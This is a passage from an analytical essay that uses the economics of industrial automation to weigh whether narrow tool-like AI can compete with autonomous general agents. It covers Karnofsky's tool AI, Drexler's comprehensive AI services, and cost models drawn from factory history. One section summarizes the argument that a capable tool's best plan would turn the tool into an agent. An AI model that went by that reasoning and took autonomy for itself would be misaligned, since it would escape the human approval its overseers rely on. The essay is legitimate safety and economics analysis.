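# Specialized machines and general-purpose agents: what industrial automation shows, and what it means for tool AI

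## The claim being tested

Anyone who automates a job has to decide how specialized the machine should be. A specialized system, such as a bottle-capping machine, does one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose system can take on many different tasks without being rebuilt. Factories, warehouses and farms have faced this choice for more than seventy years, and since about 2012 people who study the risks of advanced AI have debated a similar choice for software. One side argues that narrow, tool-like AI systems will be cheaper and more dependable than general-purpose agents, which are programs that pursue goals across many kinds of work on their own. If so, customers will prefer to buy the safer kind of AI. Otherwise, developers who build only narrow tools will be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. The industrial record is relevant because it is long and the firms in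 it were spending their own money.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the distinction on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His second objection, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute simply assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) would be an agent. He described the alternatives as two lists of instructions:

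- A tool calculates, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximize some parameter P. It then displays the result: what A is, what A would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.
- An agent makes the same calculation. It then carries out A.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Both versions of Watson would start with the same calculation, so a programmer who can write that calculation as a separate step can have the program either act on the result or display it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way and that AGI in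 "tool mode" should therefore be the default expectation. He also thought it would be far safer, because nothing in the instruction to display a result gives the program a reason to deceive the reader.

Critics told him that a tool must gather data, and so must act. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and propose further collection, and that people could give it more freedom one domain at a time as they gained experience with it. Others told him that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He answered that this would be reckless, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His case is about safety and usefulness. He did not argue that tools would outcompete agents, so any claim that they are competitive needs separate support.

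A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a small-scale version of the race. The administrator writes something that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers prove reliable. The administrator calls going from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation". This is one person's anecdote, but it comes from someone who automates for a living, and it fits fairly well with Karnofsky's own suggestion about loosening review step by step.

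Other replies disputed the safety of tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, wrote a separate *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which classed the proposal among "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". A short post called *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan a clever tool could display would turn the tool into an agent, because the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to recommend this. The poster replied that an order to stop after planning doesn't limit what the plan contains. Neither argument settles whether tools can compete with agents.

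### Services in place of a general agent

The economic case came seven years later in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed that general capability would come from a growing collection of task-focused services, such as one that translates, another that designs aircraft, and others that check the designs. He called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The collection can expand to meet any need because it includes the service of developing new services. Given such a collection, he wrote, AGI agents "offer no compelling value", by which he meant open-ended, self-modifying agents.

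Drexler's argument starts from demand. Customers and armies pay for particular results, such as a proved theorem or a spacecraft design, and care about their quality, reliability and cost. No single job requires every competence an AI could have. Covering the full range of jobs does require an ability to build new competences, but Drexler would put that ability in the development process rather than in the product. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop other AI systems. Developers can spend heavily on training, spread the expense over many copies, pool the experience of all the copies in use, and release a fixed version after testing it for its one purpose. They can also have independent services check one another's work, which is harder to arrange inside a single agent.

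He also relied on an older argument, the division of labour, whose advantages Adam Smith noted even in pin-making. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering depend on one another so little that people learn them in parallel, and merging the daily work would gain almost nothing. His example from machine learning is weaker support. He cited a 2017 translation network with thousands of small "expert" components, which came to specialize during training without being assigned specialties. But those experts were trained together as parts of one network, and a user would see a single translator. The example supports the efficiency of dividing labour, but it doesn't show whether the labour will be divided between separate products or within a single one.

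Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, illustrated the idea with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers made the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better at each. But he thought some work, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offers few past examples to train on and seems to need broad common sense. He also saw no reason why people wouldn't feel pressure to build an agent if it would be more effective than a set of services. Drexler himself expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it, but he claimed that the practical incentive is weak and that the services would come first.

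Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. The collection as a whole is as general as any agent, so demand for a wide range of abilities would not refute him. The disagreement is over whether the generality belongs to the collection or to a single agent, and it rests on something measurable, how much work it takes to make the next specialist. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that writing special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy would be infeasible, and that some of the tasks would change before anyone had finished. Drexler's answer is to automate the writing of that software. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias, read this as a claim that tasks are not very "lumpy", meaning that useful work divides into fairly small pieces. A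 later critique, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

### Branwen's two replies

Branwen, an independent writer, aimed his essay at tools in Karnofsky's sense, and his first reply is the economic one that people slow the process down. He appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before, however fast the machine becomes. If the human overseer of a trading algorithm accounts for half of the delay, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which is crippling in high-frequency trading.

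The penalty also grows as machines improve. If a machine needs nine minutes to work out a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it, the person accounts for a tenth of the total time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the person accounts for more than half.

People add errors too. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as a misclick. He adds that customers seldom want a display, since a traveller who asks for directions would rather just be there. He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places.

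Although the essay does not dwell on it, the trading algorithm and the chess engine in these examples are both narrow. Each gains from acting without human approval, and neither has to learn a second task to do so. The argument against Karnofsky's tools is strong where decisions come fast, but much weaker where a decision takes a week to prepare and an hour to approve. It has hardly any force against Drexler's services, because a service may act by itself.

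The other reply is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, which examples to study and what to try next will learn more than one given a fixed data set. Branwen cites a result from a survey by Burr Settles on how far choosing examples can reduce the number needed. The simplest case is finding the cut-off point on a line that separates two kinds of item. With random examples, the number needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. A learner that picks its own examples can halve the remaining interval each time, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

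His robot example is closer to factory work. A data set of random arm movements will contain almost no successful grips for a passive learner to learn from, but a robot that tries its best guess and then improves on it can make progress. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

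Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also leaves out price. By the same reasoning, a jointed robot arm is never worse than a simple pusher, because the arm can push, but factories still buy pushers. Branwen grants elsewhere that agents' extra flexibility makes them harder to implement and can mean that training them takes much more computing power.

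A system that learns by acting also doesn't have to act once it is in use. AlphaGo had to play to improve, but its owner could run the finished program as an adviser that only displays moves. Drexler emphasizes this separation and points out that each released version of an AI system can be fixed, so that it no longer learns. So the argument from intelligence counts much less against a tool that learned by acting and now only gives advice than against one trained only on passive data.

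### Generality and autonomy

Branwen's essay mostly responds to someone other than Drexler, though people who pushed back on Alexander's review often cited it as an answer to Drexler. Generality and autonomy can vary separately. Generality is how many different tasks a system can do without anyone rebuilding it. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each action.

| System | Generality | Autonomy |
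|---|---|---|
| Welding robot | Narrow: the same welds on one family of parts | High: nobody approves each weld |
| Route planner | Narrow: finds routes | Low: the driver decides |
| Human worker | Broad: learns new jobs with instruction | Fairly high: works under supervision, without approval of each movement |
| Coding agent | Broad within software work | Adjustable: can ask before each command or run alone |

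The welding robot is the most important example for interpreting the industrial record. Engineers approve its program once, and the robot then repeats it all shift with no person in the loop. Its success is therefore evidence for specialization, but it is no evidence for keeping a person in the loop.

The coding agent, an AI program that reads a body of code, edits it and runs the tests, also shows that the two scales are independent. Its owner can make it ask permission for every command or leave it alone for hours, and the range of jobs it can do stays the same. The route planner is a less clear-cut case than it looks. An approval step gives people control only to the extent that they use it to refuse, and Branwen points out that many drivers follow the directions blindly. He adds that Google constantly runs experiments on its users and that the service changes the traffic it reports on,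 and he asks whether the whole arrangement is still a tool.

On these scales Karnofsky and Drexler recommend nearly opposite things. Karnofsky's tool-AGI is as general as possible, and a person carries out or rejects whatever it proposes. Drexler's services are each narrow, but they include "stable, task-oriented AI agents" that act on their own. He expects the need for speed to lead people to give machines tactical control in markets and on battlefields, but he sees little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes. The phrase "narrow, tool-like systems" combines the two recommendations, which makes it too easy to treat evidence for narrowness as evidence that people will keep approving what machines do.

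### What would count for and against

Industrial machines differ in how general they are in practice. A dedicated machine does one operation on one product, which engineers also call hard or fixed automation. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator. It is flexible in principle, but its gripper, fixtures and program usually suit one task, so the setup, rather than the arm itself, makes the welding robot in the table narrow. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, and its makers sell it as able to take over many human jobs.

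Drexler applied his argument to these machines in a later essay, *Toward deep automation*. He wrote that simple devices people seldom call robots already produce most motions in a factory, and that humanoids are a retrofit for the "residual" jobs humans still do. He noted that one robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022 and sketched a calculation in which chains of single-motion devices beat general-purpose robots by a wide margin. These are illustrations from someone arguing for a position. In March 2025 he added the example of a chess-playing robot whose maker said that AI-aided engineering had cut a cost of around $40,000 to $1,000. He took this as a sign that AI will make automation cheaper. It may be, but cheaper arms would also lower the cost of general-purpose robots.

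Cost per unit of output is the most direct test of the claim. It has to include the purchase price, supervision, idle time, and changeover, which is the work and lost time needed to switch equipment from one product or task to another. Reliability, or how often the machine does the job correctly without a person stepping in, also matters. Market share under competition shows which machines buyers chose after weighing cost and reliability. The claim gains support if specialized machines stay cheaper per good part even after their owners have paid to replace them for new products, if they fail less often, and if they hold their market share where buyers could have chosen a general machine. It loses support if general machines take work from specialized ones as general machines get cheaper, or if specialized machines are worth buying only at volumes that few producers reach.

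Market share can mislead, because firms keep old equipment long after something better goes on sale, and because a general machine that was too immature to compete has not been shown to be worse. The case for human approval needs a separate test. It would be supported if firms kept having a person approve each action even when they could safely and lawfully stop.

For most of this history, the general-purpose alternative to a specialized machine was a human worker. A person can see, handle unfamiliar objects and learn a new job without being rebuilt, but a firm has to pay wages for every hour and cannot copy a trained worker the way it copies a program. The success of dedicated machines over hand labour on long production runs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how they would fare against a cheap and capable general robot. Conversely, where people kept their jobs beside the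 machines for decades, employers were often paying for generality because no specialized machine could do the work at an acceptable price.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Cost models estimate the volume at which a specialized machine pays for itself. Case histories from factories, warehouses and farms record what firms bought and what they later regretted. Deployment counts and field trials cover the general-purpose robots now in use, and controlled experiments compare general and single-task robot programs on the same tasks. Safety practice is relevant to autonomy because engineers have long had to protect people from machines that act without approval.

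## Cost models: when a specialized machine is cheaper

A dedicated machine usually costs more to buy than a flexible machine that does the same job, but less to run. It pays off only if the firm makes enough parts for the saving on each one to cover the extra purchase price. Let F be a machine's fixed cost, which the firm pays before it makes anything, and let v be the running cost per part. Making N parts then costs F + vN. Setting the two machines' costs equal and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

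N* = (F_ded − F_flex) / (v_flex − v_ded)

A dedicated machine is cheaper than a flexible one when production exceeds the break-even volume, N*. Suppose, for illustration, that the dedicated machine costs $2,000,000 plus $0.50 for each part, while the flexible one costs $400,000 plus $1.50 for each part. The dedicated machine costs $1,600,000 more up front and saves $1 on each part, so N* is 1.6 million parts.

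The formula uses the number of parts made over the machine's whole working life, which for a dedicated machine may end when its product changes. Suppose the firm makes five million parts and redesigns the part after every million. Each of the four redesigns requires either a $50,000 retooling of the flexible machine or a new dedicated machine. The flexible machine then costs $8.1 million in total and the five dedicated machines cost $12.5 million, but a single dedicated machine would be cheaper than the flexible one if the design never changed.

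| Cost per part | Five designs, one million parts each | One design, five million parts |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible machine | $1.62 | $1.58 |
| Dedicated machine | $2.50 | $0.90 |

The redesigns add four cents to the cost of each part on the flexible machine and $1.60 on the dedicated one. With five designs, dedicated machines would be cheaper only if the firm made more than about 1.88 million parts of each design. This assumes that the firm fully rebuilds the dedicated machine for each redesign. If it could reuse enough of the old machine to bring each rebuild below $900,000, dedicated equipment would be cheaper even at a million parts per design.

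Engineers use rougher rules. Assembly Magazine's *How Flexible Is Your Factory* suggests that a dedicated machine may be the better choice at five million units a year or more, or when the product will stay on the market for at least five years. According to another Assembly Magazine article, manufacturers often launch a product on flexible equipment, then move it to a dedicated system once the design is final and sales have grown. This order makes sense because a firm knows least about its volume and design at launch.

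The $50,000 retooling is realistic only for changes the builder planned for. A third Assembly Magazine piece describes a machine that assembles six versions of a support wheel for washers and dryers. An interviewee called such machines flexible but dedicated, because nobody will use one for anything else once it is tooled.

### Hand assembly, fixed machines and robots

For most products the firm can also hire people, and it has to earn a return on whatever it invests. Whitney's (2004) MIT lecture notes, *Economic Analysis of Assembly Systems*, include both in a simple model of the cost of assembling one unit. The firm makes Q units a year, each with n parts, and each part takes T seconds to assemble.

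- By hand, the cost per unit is the wage for n × T seconds of work, apart from rounding up to whole workers.
- With fixed automation, the line needs one station per part. The cost per unit is f × n × S / Q, where S is the price of a station and f is the fraction of the purchase price that the firm must recover each year.
- With flexible automation, the firm buys as many machines as the volume requires, plus one tool per part, and pays some workers to attend the machines. It recovers the fraction f of the equipment's price each year and divides the total by Q.

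Whitney's example assumes ten parts per unit, five seconds per part, a wage of $15 an hour, stations at $50,000 each and f = 0.38. Assembly by hand costs about 21 cents a unit at any volume. The fixed line costs $190,000 a year regardless of output, so it becomes cheaper than hand assembly at roughly 900,000 units a year. A line that finishes a unit every five seconds can make 1.44 million a year on single shifts, so it must run for more than 60% of the shift to break even. The model understates the line's cost because Whitney left out the wages of anyone who looks after it.

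The fraction f brings in product life. Whitney calculated it as one would for a mortgage. For a required return r and a horizon of H years,

f = r(1 + r)^H / ((1 + r)^H − 1)

At a 25% return, f is about 0.37 if the firm can use the line for five years and about 0.69 if the product lasts only two. With a two-year life, the line would need to make almost 1.7 million units a year to match the cost of hand assembly, which is more than it can produce on one shift.

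The same numbers limit what a firm should pay for a flexible machine. A worker costs $30,000 a year, and Whitney assumed that each machine takes up a quarter of a worker's time. A machine that works at a person's pace on one shift therefore saves $22,500 a year, which justifies a price of about $59,000 before tooling. If the machine takes twice as long as a person, the justified price falls below $20,000. If it keeps a person's pace through three shifts, the price can rise to nearly $180,000. Whitney called this relation a "price-time product", meaning that a buyer can accept a slower machine if it is proportionally cheaper. The wage is more than twenty years old, but readers can substitute a current one, and the calculation applies to a humanoid robot as well as to a robot arm on a bench.

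### Drexler's chain of simple devices

Drexler's sketch in *Toward deep automation* takes specialization much further, down to one machine per motion. If a product needs 1,000 motions, a factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots side by side, each performing every motion on its own copy of the product. It could instead use a chain of 1,000 devices, each performing a single motion before the product moves on.

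If a robot takes time t for each motion, it finishes a product every 1,000t. Together, the 1,000 robots finish one every t, as would a chain of 1,000 equally fast devices. Drexler supposes that each device is ten times as fast as a robot and costs a hundredth as much. The chain then has ten times the output at a hundredth of the price, or 1,000 times the throughput per dollar. The number of devices cancels out, so a chain of fifty would have the same advantage over fifty robots.

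Drexler offered these ratios as suppositions, and both look high for ordinary assembly. *Assembly System Design Issues* (Whitney, 2004) gives typical times of one to four seconds for small fixed automation and five to ten seconds for a small robot. The middle of those ranges implies a speed advantage of about three, and only the fastest station compared with the slowest robot gives ten. A fixed station in Whitney's cost example was $50,000, which would be a hundredth of the price of a robot only if the robot cost $5 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Drexler, because a station does a whole operation, such as placing a part, which can take several motions. Even so, a price advantage of five or ten seems easier to defend than one of 100.

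The calculation also assumes that the chain always has work. If a robot needs five seconds per motion, it makes 1,440 products in a 2,000-hour year, while Drexler's chain makes 14.4 million. The chain costs as much as ten robots, so its hardware is cheaper only if the firm can sell more than 14,400 products a year. That is 0.1% of the chain's capacity, so on Drexler's ratios its hardware would still be cheaper even if the chain were idle most of the time.

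Design costs change this considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot costs $100,000, a device costs $1,000, and designing, fitting and debugging each device costs another $5,000. The chain now costs $6 million instead of $1 million. If the robots last five years but the product changes every year, the firm spends $6 million a year on chains or $20,000 a year on each robot, and the break-even volume rises from 14,400 products a year to 432,000. This leaves out interest and the cost of reprogramming the robots. An annual volume of 432,000 is small for a razor or a phone charger but very large for most industrial equipment.

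Drexler allowed for much of this. He confined the claim to motions that machines repeat millions of times in surroundings that engineers can design along with them. He also conceded that designing the machines can be a costly bottleneck, though he expects AI to remove it. He was less convincing about assembling the specialized machines. He called automating that work one of the least important parts of automation because it is infrequent. But it is infrequent only if designs last. A factory that replaces its chain of machines every few months regularly needs people or machines that can assemble unfamiliar parts.

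### Reliability in series

Another weakness of a long chain is that one stopped device stops all the others if there is no storage between them. Suppose each of the 1,000 devices is ready to work 99.99% of the time and the stoppages are independent. The chain then runs about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000). If each device is ready 99.9% of the time, the chain runs only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000), or about half of the time if devices break down only while the chain is moving. When 1,000 robots work in parallel, one stopped robot reduces the group's output by only a thousandth.

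If a product takes 1,000 motions and one motion in a thousand goes wrong, only 37% of the products come out right, whether one robot makes all the motions or 1,000 devices make one each. So the chain's special disadvantage is lost running time, not defects. A device with a single motion may well make fewer errors than a robot with a thousand.

The usual remedy for lost time is a buffer, a store of part-finished products between two stations. Whitney's rule is that if a simple repair takes as long as *a* cycles of the line, the buffer should have room for 2*a* products and normally be half full. Stations downstream of a breakdown can then draw on the stock while those upstream fill the empty space.

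In the example above, Drexler's chain finishes a product every half second, so a two-minute repair lasts 240 cycles and each buffer needs room for 480 products. Nine such buffers would divide the chain into ten sections of 100 devices. At 99.9% per device, each section is ready about 90% of the time, and if the buffers covered every stoppage, the whole chain would be ready nearly that often, instead of 37% of the time. The buffers would take up floor space and hold more than 2,000 unfinished products. Whitney added that only the buffers next to the slowest station matter, though it is often hard to tell which station that is. He also warned that errors can go unnoticed in a batch of parts, so the firm may have to throw the whole batch away.

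Unreliability alone does not overturn Drexler's conclusion, since 37% of a thousandfold advantage is still large. It matters more when the other ratios are smaller. If devices are three times as fast as robots and a fifth of the price, their advantage is fifteenfold at full load but only between five and six at 37% running time. A chain with orders for less than about a fifth of that running time would then cost more than robots, even if design were free. The case for dedicated machines still holds for long, steady production, but a firm that expects to sell modest quantities can't rely on it.

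### Demand that a firm cannot predict

So far we have assumed that the firm knows how much it will sell. In practice, it orders equipment before it knows. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, reported that car makers' sales forecasts made one to three years before production had differed from actual annual sales by an average of about 40%.

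They began with two plants that can each make 100 units and two products, each equally likely to have demand for 50, 100 or 150 units. If each plant can build only one product, total expected sales are 167 units, because one plant may turn customers away while the other has spare capacity. If both plants can build both products, expected sales rise to 178. The firm could reach about the same sales by adding 15 units of capacity to each dedicated plant, but more of its capacity would stand idle.

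The gain is 11 units if the two products' sales are independent. If one product always sells well when the other sells badly, total demand is always 200 and flexible plants can meet all of it, so the gain rises to 33 units. If the two products' sales rise and fall together, flexibility gains nothing, because neither plant has spare capacity when the other is short.

Fine and Freund (1990), in *Optimal Investment in Product-Flexible Manufacturing Capacity*, modeled a firm that must buy capacity before it knows demand. The firm can mix dedicated capacity, which makes one product, with more expensive flexible capacity, which makes all of them. Once it knows demand, it chooses what to produce within that capacity. They derived the exact conditions under which buying any flexible capacity is worthwhile, and examined how the best mixture changes with equipment prices, risk and the distribution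 of demand. In their two-product example, as Fine (1989) summarized it in *Developments in Manufacturing Technology and Economic Evaluation Models*, flexible capacity is worth most when the two demands move in exactly opposite directions and least when they move exactly together. The number of products a firm sells is therefore a poor guide to how much flexibility it needs, since a firm with twenty products that all follow the same business cycle may have little use for flexible equipment.

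Ceryan and Koren (2009), in *Manufacturing capacity planning strategies*, solved a numerical example in which a new product gradually replaces an old one over three periods. If flexible capacity cost less than 10% more than dedicated capacity, the best plan was to buy only flexible capacity. If it cost over 80% more, the best plan was to buy only dedicated capacity, and in between it was to buy a mixture. A firm would probably accept such a high premium because flexible capacity can move from the old product to the new one, so the firm needs less of it. Expected sales of the old product start at 600 and those of the new one end at 700, so meeting all expected demand would take 1,300 units of dedicated capacity. Expected sales of both together never exceed 800, so 800 units of flexible capacity would be enough.

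The thresholds are specific to the example. They fell to 15% and 50% when Ceryan and Koren lowered the revenue per unit from 75 to 60. More predictable demand favoured dedicated equipment, and larger swings from period to period favoured flexible equipment. The model also assumes that both kinds of equipment cost the same to run, so it leaves out the main advantage of dedicated machines in the break-even formula.

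An earlier simulation did include a difference in running cost. Fine describes 192 runs by Hutchinson and Holland that compared transfer lines, which are fixed sequences of machines for one part, with computer-controlled systems that can make several parts. The flexible systems compared better as firms introduced new products more often, and worse as the volume per part or interest rates rose. Interest rates matter because part of the return on a flexible machine comes years later, when the firm uses it for the next product, and a high rate makes that later saving worth less today.

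### A little flexibility in the right place

In Fine and Freund's model, a firm can buy equipment that makes one product or equipment that makes all of its products. Jordan and Graves thought this choice suited machining better than assembly, where a plant can build two or three products out of many. They simulated ten plants, each with a capacity of 100 units, and ten products, each with expected sales of 100 units. They varied which plants could build which products.

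| Arrangement | Product-to-plant assignments | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one product | 10 | 853 |
| Five separate pairs of plants, each pair sharing two products | 20 | 896 |
| One closed loop through all ten plants | 20 | 950 |
| Every plant builds every product | 100 | 954 |

In the loop, each plant builds its own product and its neighbour's. If the first plant's product sells better than expected, the second plant takes the overflow. It makes room by passing some of its own product to the third, and so on around the loop until the work reaches a plant with spare capacity. Ten extra assignments therefore give about 96% of the benefit of ninety. The same number arranged in pairs gives less than half the benefit, because a pair that is over capacity can't pass work to other plants. Removing one assignment from the loop cuts expected sales from 950 to 929.

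The result held up in a case based on real vehicles and assembly plants, with figures adjusted to protect company data. Making every plant able to build all sixteen models would have raised expected sales by 9.1%, but would have required 110 new assignments of models to plants. Six well-chosen new assignments gave 94% of that gain, and many other sets of six did almost as well.

Jordan and Graves showed how quickly the benefits of flexibility run out, but they did not put a price on it, so they left open how much a firm should buy. They pointed out that the products in any one plant can be similar. One plant can build trucks and vans while another builds vans and cars, so no plant has to build both trucks and cars. In the 1995 journal version, also called *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, they added a way to find weak arrangements without a full simulation.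 For every group of products, a planner calculates the probability that the group will be short of capacity while plants that cannot build those products have some to spare. The highest of these probabilities measures how weak the arrangement is.

This result is fairly favorable to specialized machines. Much of the case for a general-purpose machine is that nobody knows what the firm will need next year, and here a network of nearly specialized plants handles that uncertainty almost as well as a network of fully general ones. But the result covers only uncertainty about how much of each product will be needed. All ten products are known from the start, and some plant already has the tooling for each, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the firm needs a product that no one foresaw.

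Switching shared equipment between products also takes time, which these simulations ignore. Fine describes a model by Karmarkar and Kekre in which a firm chooses between one large machine that alternates between two products and two small dedicated machines. The large machine costs less to buy, but it makes nothing during a changeover, and the firm has to keep stock of each product to sell while the machine makes the other. If a two-hour changeover precedes every eight-hour run, the machine loses a fifth of its time. Longer runs reduce that loss but require more stock.

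A firm that buys the wrong machine may be unable to get its money back. *Investments in Flexible Production Capacity* (He and Pindyck, 1989) models a firm that can add equipment but never sell it. The models that Fine surveyed tended to count only the purchase price of new equipment. Fine knew of none that included the disruption that new machines cause in a working plant, and he thought the hardest cost to estimate was that of developing the people to design, run and maintain the equipment. Leaving out these costs probably makes the option that needs more frequent replacement look cheaper than it is. In a market with short product lives, that option is the dedicated machine.

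Firms may also buy flexibility for reasons other than cost. In a model by Fine and Pappu, two firms each have a monopoly in their own market, and flexible equipment would let either enter the other's market. Both buy it, either to invade or to be able to retaliate, and both earn lower profits than if the equipment did not exist. A rise in sales of flexible machines therefore does not prove that they make parts more cheaply.

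### What to check in the industrial cases

Six variables largely decide these comparisons.

| Variable | What to look for | What favours specialized equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Parts made per design, since total output can mislead | Enough parts to repay the purchase price and the design work |
| Variety | How many products share the equipment, and whether their sales move together | Few products, or many whose sales rise and fall together |
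| Product life | Time until a redesign, and how much of the old equipment suits the new design | Long lives, or redesigns that leave most of the machine usable |
| Utilization | Hours of useful work, after breakdowns and gaps in orders | Steady orders and short stoppages |
| Changeover cost | Retooling, lost hours and the extra stock that long runs require | Changeovers that are slow or costly on shared equipment |
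| Freedom to redesign the environment | Whether the owner can alter the product, its packaging and the workplace | Control over all of them |

Freedom to redesign the environment helps to determine most of the numbers that go into the formulas, though none of them includes it as a term. Fine observed that the designer of a hand-built product can be somewhat sloppy, because the people who assemble it will work around a part that fits badly or report the problem. An automated line can do little of either, so the designer has to know the machines well and shape the product to suit them. A manufacturer that controls both the product and the plant can do this, for example by adding a flat surface to a part so that a simple gripper can hold it. But a parcel warehouse has to accept whatever shapes its customers send, and a fruit grower has limited control over where on the plant a strawberry will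 hang.

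## Factories: dedicated lines, programmable machines and human workers

Most of the well-documented cases of specialized machines competing with general ones come from car factories. A car maker machines engine blocks, presses sheet steel, welds and paints bodies, and fits many parts into them, so a single firm has had to choose between the two kinds of machine under very different conditions.

### Transfer lines in engine plants

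In April 1947 Delmar Harder, who ran manufacturing at Ford, set up an Automation Department to find cheap, reliable ways of moving parts from one machine to the next. Each device had to cost less than $3,000 and pay for itself within a year, according to the historian David Hounshell's account, reproduced in *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013). The limit was 10 to 15% more than a car worker earned in a year, so in practice each device had to replace at least one worker. This rule was stricter than Whitney's cost model, which requires equipment to return 38% of its price each year and would have justified spending about $7,000 to save one worker's annual wage.

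The department's showcase was an engine plant in Cleveland that opened in 1951. Its main equipment was the transfer machine, a row of machining stations with a built-in mechanism that moves every part forward one station at a time. All the stations cut at once, and each makes the same cut on every engine block that reaches it. Jürgens (2023), in *Automatisierung und Arbeit in der Automobilindustrie*, a history of automation in car making, describes a 366-metre line for cylinder blocks with 41 of these machines, which performed 555 operations. A worker set each block on the line, and nobody had to touch it again. One supervisor watched the line, and two maintenance workers changed worn tools and made repairs. The older process at Ford's River Rouge plant had needed 150 separate machines, each with an operator to load and unload it.

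The comparison of three people with 150 probably overstates the labor saved. Jürgens warns that published accounts of the plant conflict, especially on jobs. James Bright, a Harvard business professor who studied Cleveland in the mid-1950s, looked at a cylinder-block line where about a quarter of the workers did inspection and more than half patrolled a stretch of the line. The saving was still large. Ford cut the number of direct machining workers by 90% in the areas it automated, and modernizing engine production reduced employment by nearly a quarter for about the same output. Ford laid nobody off, because demand for cars was booming. Bright attributed part of the plant's productivity to its being entirely new.

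Bright thought Ford's word "automation" described little more than an extra handling device. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), he argued that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. In a 1958 book, he ranked machines on a scale of 17 levels. Transfer machines stood at level 6, where the machine's construction fixes the order of work. The highest level he found at Ford's Cleveland plant was 14. His example was a machine tool that could tell apart only two kinds of casting and send each to the right operation. The plant still employed about 4,500 people around 1954, of whom 2,700 worked directly on the production lines.

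Car makers had invested heavily in transfer machines to meet the demand that built up during the war. *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000) recounts that when they began to compete on horsepower, they found the machines could not accommodate even minor changes in engine design. The position of each drill is part of a transfer machine's structure, so moving a hole can mean rebuilding a station. In terms of the break-even formula, the horsepower race meant fewer engines were made to each design, while the line cost as much as ever. Late in the 1950s the industry turned to "building-block automation", in which transfer machines were still dedicated but were built from standard units, so that their owners could alter them more cheaply.

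Ford also limited the range of models each plant made by building more plants as it offered more models, so most plants could keep using model-specific equipment. In the mid-1960s the number of models per plant even fell. The company was flexible although its individual plants were not, which resembles both Jordan and Graves's networks of nearly specialized plants and Drexler's collection of narrow services. But a smaller firm could not have copied Ford, because it would not have had enough orders for a few models to fill a whole factory.

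### Numerical control

A workshop that makes parts in small batches can't use a transfer line's full capacity. Such shops used lathes and milling machines, which a skilled machinist could set up for almost any part. From the late 1950s, some American firms began using stored programs to guide the cutting tools instead of having machinists guide them by hand. Engineers call this method numerical control. To make a different part, the shop loads a different program and changes the cutters and clamps. The machine takes longer per part than a transfer line because it makes most of its cuts one after another, but the shop can make a batch of twenty without buying a new machine.

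According to Jürgens, only 1% of the machine tools in industry had such controls by 1968, but the share then rose quickly. Heßler's *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (2014) credits the microprocessor, which arrived in the early 1970s, with making further automation of this kind possible.

Numerical control mostly competed with machinists at hand-operated lathes, who could already make almost anything, so its success was not a victory for general machines over specialized ones. The American writer Harry Braverman argued in the 1970s that managers used the new machines to split the machinist's craft among programmers, planners, coders and operators. An operator needed four months of training, while a machinist had needed four years. Braverman saw no technical reason for the split, since machinists already knew enough about cutting metal to write the programs.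 Jürgens thinks, perhaps rightly, that Braverman romanticized the old craft. On either view, the machine's range depended on people who kept writing new programs for it, and its operator had a narrower job than the machinist had.

### The industrial robot

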